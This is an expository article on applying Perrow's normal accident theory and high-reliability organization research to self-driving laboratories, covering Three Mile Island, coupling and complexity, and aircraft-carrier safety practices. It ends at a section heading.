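# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to self-driving laboratories

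## What self-driving laboratories are and why accident theories are applied to them

In a self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments based on earlier results and automated equipment carries them out, with little or no human action between rounds. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories to search large numbers of possible recipes for, say, a better catalyst or a new drug candidate. Two theories from the sociology of technology bear on whether handing the experimental cycle to software and robots creates a system that must sometimes fail badly or one that people can run safely. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that certain systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations that run dangerous technology for long periods with almost no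 serious failure.

A laboratory needs more than robots to be self-driving. Many laboratories already automate large batches of experiments, a practice known as high-throughput experimentation, but Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, point out that people often design those experiments in full or fix the list before the campaign starts. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, similarly requires that the software both select and interpret the experiments in a feedback loop. He traces this design to Eve, a robotic system for early-stage drug discovery that used each set of screening results to choose what to screen next.

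### The closed loop and its parts

The closed loop is the repeated cycle of choosing, running, measuring and learning, in which each result determines the next experiment. For example, a laboratory might look for the liquid mixture that best conducts ions in a battery. The cycle begins with a representation of current knowledge, usually a statistical model that gives a predicted conductivity μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every possible mixture x.

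The software then selects the next mixture to try. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimization as the most widely adopted method. It uses a formula called an acquisition function to choose the next experiment based on the model. One common formula scores each mixture as μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ is a number that people set in advance, and the laboratory runs the mixture with the highest score. With a small κ, the software stays close to mixtures that have already done well. A large κ favours mixtures about which the model is least certain. This helps discovery but raises some safety concern, because the equipment may run under conditions unlike those it has run before.

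Software translates the selected proportions into a protocol, which sets how much each pump dispenses, at what rate, in what order, and how long the equipment waits between steps. Robots and pumps carry out the protocol. An instrument then applies a small alternating voltage to the liquid and records the response, from which analysis software calculates the conductivity. The result updates the model, changing both μ and σ, and the cycle starts again. *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a person supplying the goal and the laboratory performing the iterations.

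A program called the planner selects experiments. A scheduler assigns jobs to instruments and decides when they run. Software drivers below it turn a general instruction such as "dispense" into the codes that one manufacturer's pump accepts. The robots, instruments and analysis software are below the drivers. King, writing about the wider class of machines that automate science, says that "every arrow" between such parts is a potential failure point. A valid experimental design can be translated incorrectly for the instrument that must run it, and a robot can issue the intended command and still drop the vial.

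A good deal of the trouble in this arrangement probably starts with the instrument drivers. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the control software of an autonomous battery laboratory at the University of Michigan and catalogued how instruments differ. Some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity, and the conversion depends on the rotor. Some devices can confirm that a command has finished, while others return at once, so the calling program cannot tell when the work is done. Safety features also vary. Many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, whatever command the software sends, but some other devices only raise an alarm and rely on the controlling program to stop the work, with no backup if the programmer forgot that check.

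Physical layouts also vary, and Lee and colleagues contrast compact systems with systems built from separate stations. Ada, a compact platform for making thin films, groups a spin-coater, a plate heater and its analytical tools around one robotic handler. In A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, robots carry samples between a powder dispenser, a tube furnace and an X-ray diffractometer. Systems with separate stations are easier to extend than compact ones but harder to control, and they need more coordinating software and have more ways for a handover to go wrong.

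### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade these laboratories on a scale that they modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, give its five levels as assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. They place A-Lab at level four, where design, execution and analysis of experiments go ahead with minimal human intervention, along with a few others such as Ada and Adam, an early robot that studied yeast genetics. They name no platform at level five. (Scales differ. King uses six levels, numbered from zero, so a bare "level four" can mislead.)

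Even at level four, people still work in the laboratory. Canty and colleagues expect technicians to monitor signals, repair and recalibrate equipment and restock supplies, while users choose hypotheses and watch the learning process on a screen. People also set the operational design domain, the stated range of materials, conditions and actions within which an automated system may operate. Canty and colleagues write that laboratories either run into the limits of their hardware and software or deploy their systems conservatively to reduce risk. A low number of accidents so far would therefore be weak evidence that the technology is safe, because operators have mostly kept it away from dangerous work.

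### Hazards, accidents, near misses and slack

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. If a vial of solvent cracks on a robot's work surface, a few centimetres from a hot plate, the laboratory is in a hazardous state while flammable vapour hangs near the plate. If the ventilation clears the vapour before the plate warms up, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. If the vapour ignites and destroys the equipment, the event is an accident, which *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (2009) defines as an event involving an unacceptable loss. Slack is spare time, capacity or material that lets people notice and correct a fault before it does harm. In this example, slack could be ten idle minutes before the plate switches on, or a second plate that can take over the work while someone cleans up.

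The word "unacceptable" matters in a research setting, because experiments fail all the time. A reaction that yields nothing is not an accident. A month of wrong measurements is harder to classify, because nobody is hurt, but a laboratory that has published the results might well call the loss unacceptable. The same work separates safety from reliability, which it treats as the probability that a component meets its specification. The hot plate in the example may be perfectly reliable, yet it lights the vapour by heating on command.

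Most of the hazards in a self-driving laboratory are those of any chemistry or biology laboratory. Solvents burn, sealed vessels hold pressure, and lithium cells can overheat and catch fire. Yang and colleagues mention heat sealers that stay hot long after use, and centrifuges that can release infectious droplets if the rotor is unsealed. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety architecture for these laboratories, adds toxic release, radiation in some physics laboratories, and thermal runaway, in which a reaction produces heat faster than it can lose it. Automation introduces moving machinery, and Wu and colleagues list unintended robot motion and spills among the consequences of a fault.

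Laboratories mostly work with grams and millilitres of material, whereas power reactors and chemical plants hold hazardous material by the tonne. The gas that escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. R&D World recounts a smaller accident in a university laboratory that people ran by hand, where a sample detonated and a student lost three fingers and suffered severe burns and permanent eye damage. In an earlier near miss, someone in the same research group had mistakenly scaled a preparation up to 30 grams. A serious failure in most self-driving laboratories would therefore mean a maimed colleague, a burnt-out room or months of lost work. Biology is the exception because pathogens multiply, so a small starting quantity does not limit the harm.

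The university had not formally documented either of the two near misses before that explosion, and this seems to be usual. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* cites anecdotal evidence that close calls without injury are far more common than injuries, and says they are rarely reported unless they cause severe property damage. In one survey it cites, 25 to 38 percent of respondents who had been involved in an accident or injury did not tell the researcher in charge. The safety records of ordinary laboratories are therefore a poor baseline for judging automated ones.

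### When nobody stands at the bench

Moving people away from the bench protects them from accidents such as fires. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) credits enclosed liquid handlers and interlocks (devices that block a machine from running in an unsafe state) with reducing operators' exposure to hazardous substances. The protection is only partial, since conventional automation still needs people to set it up, supervise it and step in frequently. They may step in when a robot has stopped halfway through a transfer or a metal plate is still hot.

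Scientists who run a laboratory remotely have a harder time noticing when something is going wrong. A trained chemist recognizes the signs of a reaction about to run away, and *Safe-SDL* points out that ordinary laboratory safety rules assume such a person is present. Remote scientists have logs, dashboards and sensor readings. Yang and colleagues distinguish explicit failures, which produce an error signal, from implicit ones, which produce none. A liquid handler that finds an empty well reports it and stops. An incubator whose calibration has lapsed keeps reporting the expected temperature while the chamber is at a different one. The error affects every run in the queue, though a person working beside the incubator might notice it.

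In a closed loop, such an error can also affect later experiments, because the wrong reading updates the model that helps select the next experiment, which the equipment then carries out. *Safe-SDL* describes how faulty sensors can distort the planner's information about the laboratory and how a planner's mistake can lead to physical damage. In a hand-run laboratory, a person usually considers an odd result before it influences the next experiment.

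Having a person present is easy to overrate as a safeguard. The student in the detonation had witnessed the 30-gram mistake himself, and the work went on. A fair comparison recognizes that both arrangements are imperfect. People get tired and hurried, though they can smell solvent. Automated equipment doesn't tire, but it detects only what its designers thought to measure.

### The two theories, and what applying them involves

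*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow wrote his book partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system will eventually have an accident if it combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with little spare time or material and few alternatives. Several small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated, and the disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which one part fails and the consequences follow in an expected sequence.

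Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's own example of a person trying to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside the apartment, the neighbour's car will not run, and a bus strike removes the last way to get there. Each failure is trivial and had a backup. Perrow attributed the outcome to how the arrangements were connected.

High-reliability researchers, by contrast, began with organizations that were prone to failure but had not failed, according to *Organizing for Reliability*. They concluded that technology and backup equipment alone do not explain this record, and that much of it comes from staff who habitually treat small faults as warnings and distrust simple explanations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) claims that strong safety performance can sometimes last despite unreliable components if the organization actively manages their limits.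 Both camps use nuclear power plants as examples, since Perrow's founding case came from one and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists them among the organizations that consistently avoid catastrophe.

The two theories imply different spending priorities for anyone building a self-driving laboratory. If Perrow's argument fits, extra training and vigilance will not remove the risk, and the money should go to simpler systems, more slack and smaller quantities of anything dangerous. If the high-reliability argument fits, a complicated laboratory can be safe provided the people around it are organized well enough. That second approach is difficult to apply here because the organizations that theory is based on depended on experienced staff close to the work, and self-driving laboratories are built largely to do without them.

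No published work appears to apply either theory in full to these laboratories, but several come close. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy's *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* extends Perrow's framework to AI in general, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies high-reliability principles to AI agents. MLO's *High reliability safety in the laboratory* recommends the same principles for laboratories staffed by people. The closest in subject, *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), examines safety by comparison with other autonomous technologies such as cars. Wu and colleagues describe cascading failures and "tightly coupled" hardware and software, a term Perrow also uses, but they do not test his theory.

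Anyone applying these theories to self-driving laboratories therefore has to reason from the theories' own criteria, using evidence from laboratories where it exists. The conclusions are more tentative than those of a study of accident records would be, and they depend a good deal on exactly what Perrow meant by complexity and coupling.

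## Why Perrow held that some systems are bound to have accidents

Perrow called an accident "normal" for a system if it follows from the system's own design, even if it is very rare. In *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), he remarks that it is normal for people to die, though each person dies only once.

Perrow starts from the uncontroversial premise that anything can fail. He groups the sources of failure under the acronym DEPOSE: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Engineers add backups and alarms to handle individual failures, but combinations of failures are much harder to prepare for. The reactor at Three Mile Island had between one and two thousand valves, and a thousand valves make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but Perrow claims that in some systems a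 few will get past every safeguard, and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two main water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat from the radioactive core to a secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Ohio University's chapter-by-chapter *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes the first seconds of the accident on 28 March 1979.

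1. About a cup of water leaked from the seals of a unit that cleans the secondary water. The leak probably set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps. The turbine then shut down.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against closed valves, because a maintenance crew had shut the valves two days earlier and had not reopened them. Two lights on the control panel could have alerted the operators. A repair tag hanging from a switch covered one of them, and it took eight minutes for anyone to discover the problem.
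3. The core grew hotter. Control rods stopped the chain reaction, though the products of fission go on giving off heat for days. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as its designers intended. It then stuck open.
4. The indicator for that valve registered only that the command to close had gone out. The operators took the valve to be closed, and for 140 minutes cooling water escaped through it, about a third of the core's capacity.

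All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. Perrow adds in his 2001 encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that three of them had happened before and that staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

The operators then made things worse. Pumps were injecting cold water into the core, and the operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank whose cushion of steam absorbs shocks in the pipes. If water fills the tank, the cushion disappears and a shock can break the pipes. The circuit was losing water, but the level in the tank was rising, which ordinarily means that the circuit holds too much. Steam forming in the core had made the reading misleading, and no gauge measured the water level in the core itself. The operators cut back the injection, as they had been trained to do.

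Other clues were also unreliable. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, notes that the relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe could not be trusted. So many alarms sounded that the operators switched some of them off, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. When hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded inside the containment building, the instruments recorded a spike in pressure. An operator testified that the staff had dismissed the spike as a possible instrument fault, which was understandable because several instruments were faulty. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits the rescue of the rest to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw the problem with a fresh eye.

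The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident put most of the blame on the operators. The Essex Corporation, hired by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a consultant, instead blamed the equipment design, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow goes further and argues that most "operator errors" become errors only once investigators have worked out what was happening.

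One difficulty for Perrow's argument is that some people foresaw the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo passed between departments for months. When a colleague finally asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, he replied that there was no problem, and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described the whole sequence before the accident.

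Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and it had no reasonable way to analyse them. This is only partly convincing, since one memo the manufacturer had already drafted might well have prevented this accident. His better evidence comes from after the accident, when the company did send the warning out. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, which proved dangerous because they made a different sequence of failures worse. The instructions were then revised to something close to the old version.

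### The marks of a complex system

In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. The book separates them, and contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which operators expect or can at least see. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the crane driver understands at once what is happening, so Perrow counts the interaction as linear.

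He lists features that make complex interactions more likely. The main ones are these:

- Proximity, where unrelated parts sit close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash fell where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.
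- Common-mode connections, where one part serves several subsystems. A heat exchanger that carries waste heat from one process to another disrupts both when it fails, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. The result is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.
- Unfamiliar feedback loops. At Three Mile Island the rising level led operators to reduce the cooling water, the loss of water produced more steam, and the steam kept the reading high.
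- Indirect information, where staff must infer what they cannot measure, as with the water level in the core.
- Limited understanding of the process. Operators at one chemical plant had a procedure for lowering the gas pressure in a furnace, which told them to judge the pressure from a temperature reading. Only after the furnace failed did the engineers learn that over part of the range the extra fuel went unburned, and the temperature did not respond.

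Perrow also points to interconnected subsystems, limited substitutes, and many controls that affect each other. In 1978 an operator at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb while changing it in a control panel. The bulb short-circuited sensors and controls, and the operators could no longer tell what condition the reactor was in.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with how advanced the equipment is. Perrow classifies fighter-plane production as linear, though it is not simple, and universities as complex, though they use little sophisticated technology. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. The Ohio review puts the linear share at perhaps 90 percent in an accident-prone system, compared with 99 percent in others. Processes that transform materials, as chemistry does, tend to be more complex than processes that assemble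 them, because people often know that a transformation works without knowing why.

### The marks of tight coupling

Perrow took the term "tight coupling" from mechanics, where it means there is no "slack or buffer or give" between two items (quoted in HiddenCove's essay *When Accidents Are Normal*).

| Mark of tight coupling | Tight example | Loose example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps cannot wait | Steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes | A university can delay a decision or retract it |
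| The steps have one possible order | A senior course that builds on an intermediate one | General courses that students take in any order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | A hydroelectric dam | A car maker that can contract out a part or change its material |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Continuous drug manufacture, where a deviation can run from raw material to finished product | A process whose half-finished output will keep in storage |
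| The only buffers are those that designers planned | Emergency coolant pumps in a nuclear plant | A substitute for an absent teacher |

The last row matters most in an emergency. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly depend on what the designers anticipated. Even then, a little improvisation is possible. At Three Mile Island, the staff cooled the core with two pumps not designed for the purpose. One failed quickly and the other ran for days.

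Perrow warns that loose coupling is also risky, because designers who believe that people will always find some way to recover often leave out quite obvious safety devices.

### The chart

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart with four cells. Systems in the same cell have little else in common.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport, some continuous processing such as drugs and bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, recombinant DNA |
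| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Research and development firms, universities, mining, welfare agencies |

The top right cell holds the systems prone to normal accidents. A dam failure can kill thousands, but people can usually understand it. A university constantly produces unexpected interactions and even values them, and it has time to correct the ones that go badly.

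Perrow classed research and development firms with universities, as complex but loosely coupled, but he put recombinant DNA work in the dangerous cell of his chart, among systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In the early 1970s, scientists worried about making a hybrid organism of unknown infectivity that might survive in people. Perrow writes that when such a material finds a new ecological niche, the resulting links can be unexpected, poorly understood and hard to trace back to their source. He therefore did not treat research as inherently safe. The research firms on his chart had slack, much of it because people could stop, wait, or do things in another order.

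Perrow placed systems on the chart by his own judgement, and his placements are not wholly consistent. The chart puts marine transport among the linear systems, but his encyclopedia article opens by naming it as a complex, tightly coupled one. Critics have taken this objection further, and systems engineers object to the scheme's overall pessimism, which *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls unnecessary.

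Perrow says that most systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have found ways to become less so. Air traffic control, for example, became safer when separation rules and narrow lanes kept aircraft apart. Such changes usually make a system less efficient. He describes Canada's nuclear reactors as reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

### How much "inevitable" claims

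If a system has a probability q of a system accident in any one year, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − q)^T, which approaches 1 as T grows, for any q above zero. If q were one in a thousand, to pick an illustrative figure, one plant would have about a 3 percent chance of a system accident in thirty years, and a hundred such plants would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one among them.

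This arithmetic also applies to other systems, such as bridges. Perrow's distinctive view is that, in a complex, tightly coupled system, good parts, training and management cannot bring q close to zero, and analysts cannot estimate q well because they cannot list the combinations that matter.

Perrow's evidence for this is mostly cases, and only a small minority of them are system accidents. According to the Ohio review, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow thought a tenth of these were accidents and 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year, none of them catastrophic. He also says his theory does not cover the most notorious disasters of the period, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because they resulted from large and avoidable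 mistakes.

Perrow cites statistical work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants. He says their results support the theory. The largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, because people had kept adding and linking processes for longer than any employee could remember. However, the computer failures that many people feared at the start of 2000 stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world is less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and concluded that the theory suits single systems better than networks of them.

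### Who should be in charge

Perrow's theory also addresses who should make decisions. Unexpected interactions require decentralized decisions, since only the people close to the equipment are likely to notice a small oddity and work out what it means. Tight coupling requires centralized decisions, since there is no time to consult and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. A dam can therefore work well under central control, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments, but a nuclear plant needs centralized and decentralized control at the same time.

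Three Mile Island shows the conflict between fixed rules and operators' judgement. If the operators had followed a rule never to reduce the injection of cooling water, they would have kept the core covered, but in some other accident that rule might have burst the pipes. If the choice had been left to their judgement, they would have had to rely on readings that nobody could interpret. Perrow writes of his attempts to resolve this conflict that "we could not find a way to have both."

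Perrow found the same conflict elsewhere. In the first American crewed spaceflights, designers and ground controllers ran nearly everything and the astronaut was almost a passenger. In some chemical plants, operators overrode the central automatic system and shut sections down by hand. He thought risky systems generally erred towards centralization because designers and managers prefer it. He also worried that fear of accidents would be used to justify authoritarian organizations.

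This part of the theory is the most open to dispute. It assumes that an organization can have only one pattern of authority at a time, or at least cannot change quickly from one to another. Researchers who studied high-reliability organizations say they saw such quick changes.

### Sagan's study of nuclear command

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by asking which one better explained each accident or near miss he studied in the United States' nuclear defence system. The system was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since few organizations have had more money, more discipline or a stronger motive to avoid accidents. According to Perrow's summary, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate.

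In one of the false alarms that Perrow describes, screens at several American command posts announced incoming missiles. The officers knew that the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had picked up a launch, but when it recurred three days later, bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that routed messages. The device constantly sent a test message to confirm that the channel was open, in the same format as a real warning but with a zero for the number of missiles. The chip changed the zero to a two. Headquarters had a record of what the device was supposed to send but no monitor for what it was sending, the same flaw as in the valve indicator at Three Mile Island.

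Sagan also added bounded rationality and group interest to the theory. Bounded rationality is the limit on how much people can know and work out. In a risky system, goals are unclear, staff come and go, and people match solutions to problems almost at random. Group interest matters because the organizations that ran the nuclear system had goals of their own, and safety came second to those goals and to production pressure. Perrow reports Sagan's finding that training was often ineffective, that staff often did not learn from accidents, and that some of the lessons they did draw were counterproductive. This finding is central to the dispute because high-reliability theory relies on training and learning to keep risk down.

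The study is strong evidence about how organizations learn but weaker evidence about whether accidents are inevitable. A near miss can support either side, because it shows both that the safeguards nearly failed and that they held. None of the false alarms started a war. Perrow also had reason to summarize the book favourably, since it supported his own theory.

Scott Snook later reached a related conclusion by studying a disaster in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters carrying United Nations peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. He described it as a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of safe daily operations, the fighter pilots, the helicopter crews and the controllers in a radar aircraft had each departed from written procedure in small, sensible ways, until their practices were no longer compatible. Snook called this gradual departure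 from procedure "practical drift".

### The theory applied to AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's idea to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating "normal AI accidents", and Bianchi and colleagues built on it in 2023. They regard AI systems as highly complex because nobody can directly interpret how a large neural network will process a new input. Older translation software worked in separate steps, each needing its own check that would catch an error before it spread, but a single network that does the whole job has no such checks.

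They add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Almost anyone can obtain and run an AI model, whereas few can build a reactor, so failures can start in many more places. People also put AI systems into use that work only up to a certain level of accuracy, often on data unlike their test data.

Their paper departs somewhat from Perrow's definitions. They cite the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 as a sign of complexity, but Perrow held that a large number of components does not make a system complex in his sense. They also define coupling as how far components depend on each other, which leaves out time. Two programs can depend on each other entirely and still be loosely coupled if the second can wait until someone has checked the output of the first. Their practical suggestion does fit Perrow's theory. They propose that a car controlled through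 a language model should ask its user to confirm an operation before carrying it out, which puts a pause back into the system.

In 2023 they judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. That judgement is now out of date, because developers routinely let language models call tools, other programs and other models without a person in between.

### What the theory predicts for a closed-loop laboratory

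Perrow did not write about self-driving laboratories. The predictions below follow from his argument if such a laboratory is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and most of them could turn out to be wrong.

1. The worst accidents will come from several small faults that meet, such as a lapsed calibration, a late robot and a valve in the wrong position. Staff will have seen most of these faults before and coped with them. If the worst accidents mostly trace back to one broken part and an expected sequence, the theory has failed here.
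2. People will misread the accident while it is happening, because the readings will fit some familiar and harmless explanation. In a closed loop the planner may misread it too.
3. Investigators will find warnings in the logs afterwards, among a great many similar messages that came to nothing.
4. Trouble will gather where separate experiments share something, for example a robot arm, a solvent line, a power supply or a piece of driver software, or where unrelated equipment stands close together.
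5. Running the laboratory faster will turn more faults into accidents even if the number of faults stays the same. Shorter gaps between steps and unattended nights both remove the slack in which someone could notice.
6. Better parts, training and procedures will reduce component failure accidents but leave a remainder that yields only to simpler, slower or smaller-scale work.
7. Some accidents will start in the safety equipment, since added safeguards add connections.
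8. Laboratories will struggle over who may stop a run. A technician in the room may spot the odd detail without knowing what the planner is about to do, while a remote scientist who can see the whole schedule cannot smell the solvent.
9. Any one laboratory will probably go for years without a system accident, so clean records at a handful of sites will say little. The first ones should appear as the number of laboratories and their running hours grow.

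## How high-reliability organizations keep hazardous work safe

High-reliability theory starts from organizations that had fewer serious accidents than Perrow's account would predict. When Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini published a paper on such organizations in 1991, American air traffic controllers were handling aircraft more than 75 million times a year. La Porte and Consolini reported no mid-air collision between aircraft under positive radar control, in which a controller directs aircraft by radar. On the Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews move jets around a crowded deck, they reported about one contact between aircraft in every 7,000 moves.

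A clean safety record is stronger evidence when there were more occasions for an accident. If an accident has probability q on each occasion and the occasions are independent, the chance of none in n occasions is (1 − q)^n, which drops below 5 percent once q exceeds roughly 3/n. One year of 75 million handlings without a collision therefore suggests that q is below about one in 25 million. Ten ships that go ten years without a disaster provide only 100 ship-years, which rules out little beyond rates above about 3 percent a year. The record is impressive for work that crews repeat constantly, but it is much weaker evidence about the rare accidents that most concerned Perrow.

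### The Berkeley project

Research on high-reliability organizations began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, soon joined by Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the group was worried by a run of catastrophes that seemed to have organizational causes. They chose to study three organizations that had avoided such catastrophes: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. Accounts differ on which part of the utility they studied. Roberts names its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, while the group's early work names the management of its power grid. People from all three organizations met at a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, and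 their managers left feeling that they faced the same problems.

The group soon gave up on formal interviews and questionnaires and observed the work directly, because a researcher must know what is worth asking before writing a questionnaire. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe following the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* under four captains, through training and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits this kind of fieldwork with reinvigorating the study of high-risk organizations.

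Air traffic control was much as one would expect a safe organization to be. Controllers trained for a long time, few left, and fixed rules kept aircraft five miles apart. The safety of the aircraft carriers was harder to explain, because many sailors were about twenty years old, half of the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months. About every eighteen months, the crew had to rebuild its working arrangements almost from scratch, on ships that no single person fully understood.

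### Authority that moves

The Berkeley researchers responded to Perrow's conflict between centralized and decentralized control by arguing that one crew can use each in turn. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarizes the three patterns of authority that La Porte and Consolini described. In quiet periods, people follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, the same people defer to whoever has the relevant skill, so a junior specialist may direct a superior. In emergencies, they follow a script that everyone already knows.

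On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to halt operations if they see a danger, without asking anyone first. According to Rochlin and colleagues, superiors may later criticize the decision, but they do not penalize a sailor who is wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who is right. Sailors therefore risk little by raising a false alarm, though a halt still delays the ship's work.

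This answers Perrow's claim about organizations well, but it only partly answers his claim about accidents. Authority can move to the expert only if somebody has the expertise, and in Perrow's worst cases nobody on the spot understands what is happening. Still, a crew used to listening to whoever has noticed something might have diagnosed the trouble at Three Mile Island sooner.

### Overlapping oversight

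A jet landing on a carrier hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and an arresting engine below brings it to a stop. Crews must set each of four such engines for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the tailhook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

Separate teams in different compartments set the aircraft carrier's arresting-gear engines by hand. Two other stations repeat the settings over the communications net, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but they react almost at once to anything that departs from the routine. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had logged 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

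If n listeners each miss a wrong setting with probability m, and they miss independently, then all of them miss it with probability m^n. Twelve people who each overlook three errors in ten would all overlook the same error about one time in two million. This low probability depends on their errors being independent. If something persuades all twelve that a different aircraft is approaching, they will all approve the wrong setting, and a thirteenth listener would not help. The separate compartments reduce this danger. Rochlin and colleagues point out that a collective mistake could then start only in the tower, where the Navy has placed further checks.

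Across the whole fleet, the record is slightly worse. Experienced deck chiefs estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million settings, or one in 250,000 landings. Crews did not document errors that they caught in time, so nobody can say how much of this record is due to listeners catching wrong settings and how much to crews rarely making them.

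Each unit also normally works below its limit so that it can take over tasks from another unit that fails, a practice the researchers call "stressing the survivor". Most officers can do several jobs besides their own. In the Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat, several people seem to be doing nothing except watching their colleagues, and a manager looking for inefficiency would probably remove them.

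### Constant training

Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as "one gigantic school", in which all but the most junior people teach and learn at the same time. Much of what they teach appears in no manual. Written procedures forbid actions that have gone badly in the past but offer little guidance on making the whole ship run smoothly. The *Carl Vinson* tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG, but for it to work as intended, somebody would have had to enter almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which the researchers call a near-impossible requirement.

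Rochlin and colleagues also credit the high turnover with some of the ship's reliability. New officers question the way things work, long-serving chief petty officers defend it, and their arguments keep people looking at details that a settled crew might stop noticing. The researchers regard stability and routine as dangerous because they lead to complacency. This is hard to reconcile with their view of air traffic controllers, whose low turnover they count as a strength. Perhaps turnover helps only where an organization has to train everyone continuously to cope with it.

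The best evidence for training comes from occasions when crews had less of it. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. They passed, but the observers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during the years of the study. The researchers thought that a difficult exercise, which combined parts of two usually done separately, may have contributed. These are only two episodes, and outsiders judged them by eye, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they at least show performance slipping when crews had less training.

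### Five processes

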